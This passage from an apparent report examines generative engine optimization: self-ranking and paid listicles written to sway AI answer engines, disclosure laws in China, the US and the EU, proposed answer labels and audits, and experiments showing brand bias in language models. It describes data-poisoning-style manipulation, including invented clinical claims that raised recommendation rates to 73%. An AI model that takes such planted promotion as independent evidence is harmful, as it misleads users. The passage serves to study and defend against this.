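Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports that when an interviewer asked Google's John Mueller about listicles and similar tactics, he replied that Google's systems would eventually catch up. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports a 38% fall in citations of self-ranking listicles, based on newer data from Ray, a consultant whose earlier study found no clear decline. Brands that ranked themselves first were also missing from 83% of the AI answers that used their pages. This is better evidence of a decline than the earlier counts, at least for Google, but it doesn't show that the spam policy caused it.

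*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, and that OpenAI states it generates the answers independently of them. This commitment covers money paid to OpenAI, but not money that Brindlepay pays to a blogger whose page ChatGPT then reads.

Some companies also publish guidance for their models. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to treat instructions inside retrieved text as information with no authority. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for scepticism towards content from low-quality or unreliable websites. These principles help with concealed commands and obvious junk, but Brindlepay's listicle may be well written, contain no commands and still be a poor source on whether Brindlepay is the best.

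### What disclosure laws cover

Most laws on hidden advertising predate answer engines. They generally depend on whether a person can tell that something is advertising, so it is somewhat unclear how they apply to pages that people rarely read.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach a page written for a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Advertising Law, Article 14, and a 2024 enforcement guide | Advertising must be identifiable, including online content that promotes a product without a label | Yes, if the page is a public advertisement; an accurate one still needs a label |
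| China's 2026 campaign against misuse of AI | Includes malicious marketing through GEO, which the regulator calls a form of AI data poisoning | Yes, explicitly |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Endorsement Guides | Endorsers should disclose payments and other ties that the audience would not expect | Probably, if the claim reaches consumers, but the guides focus on what people see |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024 | Bans fake reviews and company-controlled review sites that pose as independent | The false review or site can break the rule, whatever audience the publisher had in mind |
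| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Bans fake consumer reviews, undisclosed paid editorial content and traders posing as consumers | Probably, if the practice is connected with selling to consumers |

China has gone furthest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, launched its campaign on 30 April 2026, about six weeks after the television exposé of the fictitious wristband. The regulator's bulletin of 2 September named malicious GEO marketing. The bicycle brand's campaign changed format within days of that bulletin, but *GEOHunter* does not establish whether the bulletin was the reason. The number of accounts publishing promotion each month had not fallen after the television exposé.

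Under the US review rule, Brindlepay may publish a list on its own clearly branded website, although false claims in it can still be deceptive. If it secretly runs "Independent Payroll Reviews" and ranks itself first there, it breaks the rule. The EU directive protects consumers, so it would cover a skincare seller's page but not Brindlepay's sales to other businesses. A separate EU directive covers advertising that misleads businesses.

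Users of an answer engine may read paid promotion without a label even when nobody has clearly broken the disclosure rules. Suppose a blogger writes "Sponsored by Brindlepay" at the top of a review. People who read the review see the label, but an answer engine can use the review and leave the label out. The EU requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking, but Brindlepay paid the blogger, not the engine.

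### Labels, audits and a view of the alternatives

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wen and colleagues propose that an AI system's answer include a label when a commercial tie affects the cited evidence or the way the answer presents it. They would use the label only when there are fairly unambiguous signals, such as affiliate links, a website's own "sponsored" tag or structured information about funding. They also ask policymakers to extend disclosure rules like the FTC's to answer engines. They declare no financial conflicts of interest.

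Critics could object that labels will sometimes be wrong, and that people may distrust a labelled claim even when it's true. Wen and colleagues respond that engines can accept missing some promotion to avoid false alarms. They say engines can also test different wordings on users and explain that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false.

A more serious problem is that these signals mostly identify publishers who disclose their ties. A paid network that tags nothing therefore avoids the label that an honest blogger gets for tagging a sponsored link. The position paper notes this incentive to hide ties and recommends ranking covert promoters lower. Checks that don't depend on the publisher's honesty, such as matching owners or comparing account histories, would also help.

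To reduce the concentration of influence in a few engines, Wen and colleagues propose a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence. For the payroll question, the panel could list the pages the engine found but didn't use. They also want regulators to require a general description of how each engine determines which sources are eligible.

Finally, they recommend outside audits that put the same questions to several engines daily for two weeks, then weekly, and record which sites keep appearing. They estimate the cost at $50 to $300, but that mostly covers search fees. According to their own price table, 10,000 to 30,000 full answers would cost $73 to $975, depending on the engine and the number of questions, which a university or consumer group could still afford.

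### Does discounting self-publication protect famous brands?

A new company may have no reviews, so its own website is almost the only place to learn about it. If an AI system ignores that website, its answer may name a well-known brand instead.

Chu and Hou's experiments show that this is a real risk. They gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

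A small rating advantage was often enough to change the result. An invented brand rated about 0.1 stars higher won 64% of the time, with rates ranging from 22% for Claude Sonnet to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Across a larger set of trials, product details such as price and rating explained 82% of the variation in ranking, and the brand name explained about 1%.

An engine that discards everything a new company publishes could therefore again favor the famous brand whenever the products otherwise seem equal. It could instead keep the price, ingredients and other details that users can check, and discount the company's praise for itself. In the payroll example, the engine would still consider Brindlepay's features but disregard its first place in its own list.

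Accepting every claim would instead favor newcomers that make up trials over those that tell the truth. When Chu and Hou added marketing text, including invented clinical evidence, to an otherwise identical unknown product, the models recommended it 73% of the time.

If every newcomer makes such claims, the advantage mostly disappears. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one of the nine invented brands used them, but recovered to 94% when all nine did. Chu and Hou warn that brands that didn't join in received no recommendations. Those brands had also received none before any others optimized, so the experiment doesn't show that they lost anything.

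The models received the product details directly, without a web search. In a small test with a retrieval step, the real brand never ranked among the five results most similar to the question, and its share fell to zero. The brand's advantage may therefore be smaller, or even reversed, in some engines. Chu and Hou work at universities, though they wrote partly for marketers.

In data from live engines, famous brands appear far more often than obscure ones. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) studied 102 brands between March and May 2026, using questions about a product category that didn't name the brand. On the first day of tracking, the 11 household names appeared in 73% of relevant answers, the 36 established brands in 44%, and the 55 small brands in 11%. Kumar works for Ranqo, which has a commercial interest in a large gap because it sells visibility tracking and advice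 on improving visibility.

The gap could exist even if the engines are fair, because the household names may have better products, or products that suit more people. Kumar also sorted the brands partly by their Wikipedia and press coverage, which answer engines can read, so some of the gap comes from how he defined the groups.

His citation data are more useful for judging the objection. Among answers that mentioned a tracked brand, only 2.9% of citations went to the brand's own website, and 75% went to the websites of other companies. An AI system that discounted brands' praise for themselves would therefore directly affect few of these citations. It could affect far more by discounting what companies write about their competitors, which might help a newcomer that its larger rivals leave out of their lists.

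An engine can also treat a lack of evidence differently from bad evidence. If a new tool called Fernroll meets the user's stated needs but nobody independent has tested it, the answer could add, "Fernroll is a newer option at £4 per employee. I found no independent reviews." This lets users learn about a new product without presenting its maker's claims as an independent assessment. Someone making false claims could get a product mentioned the same way, so for medicines or investments the engine should require independent evidence before suggesting a product.
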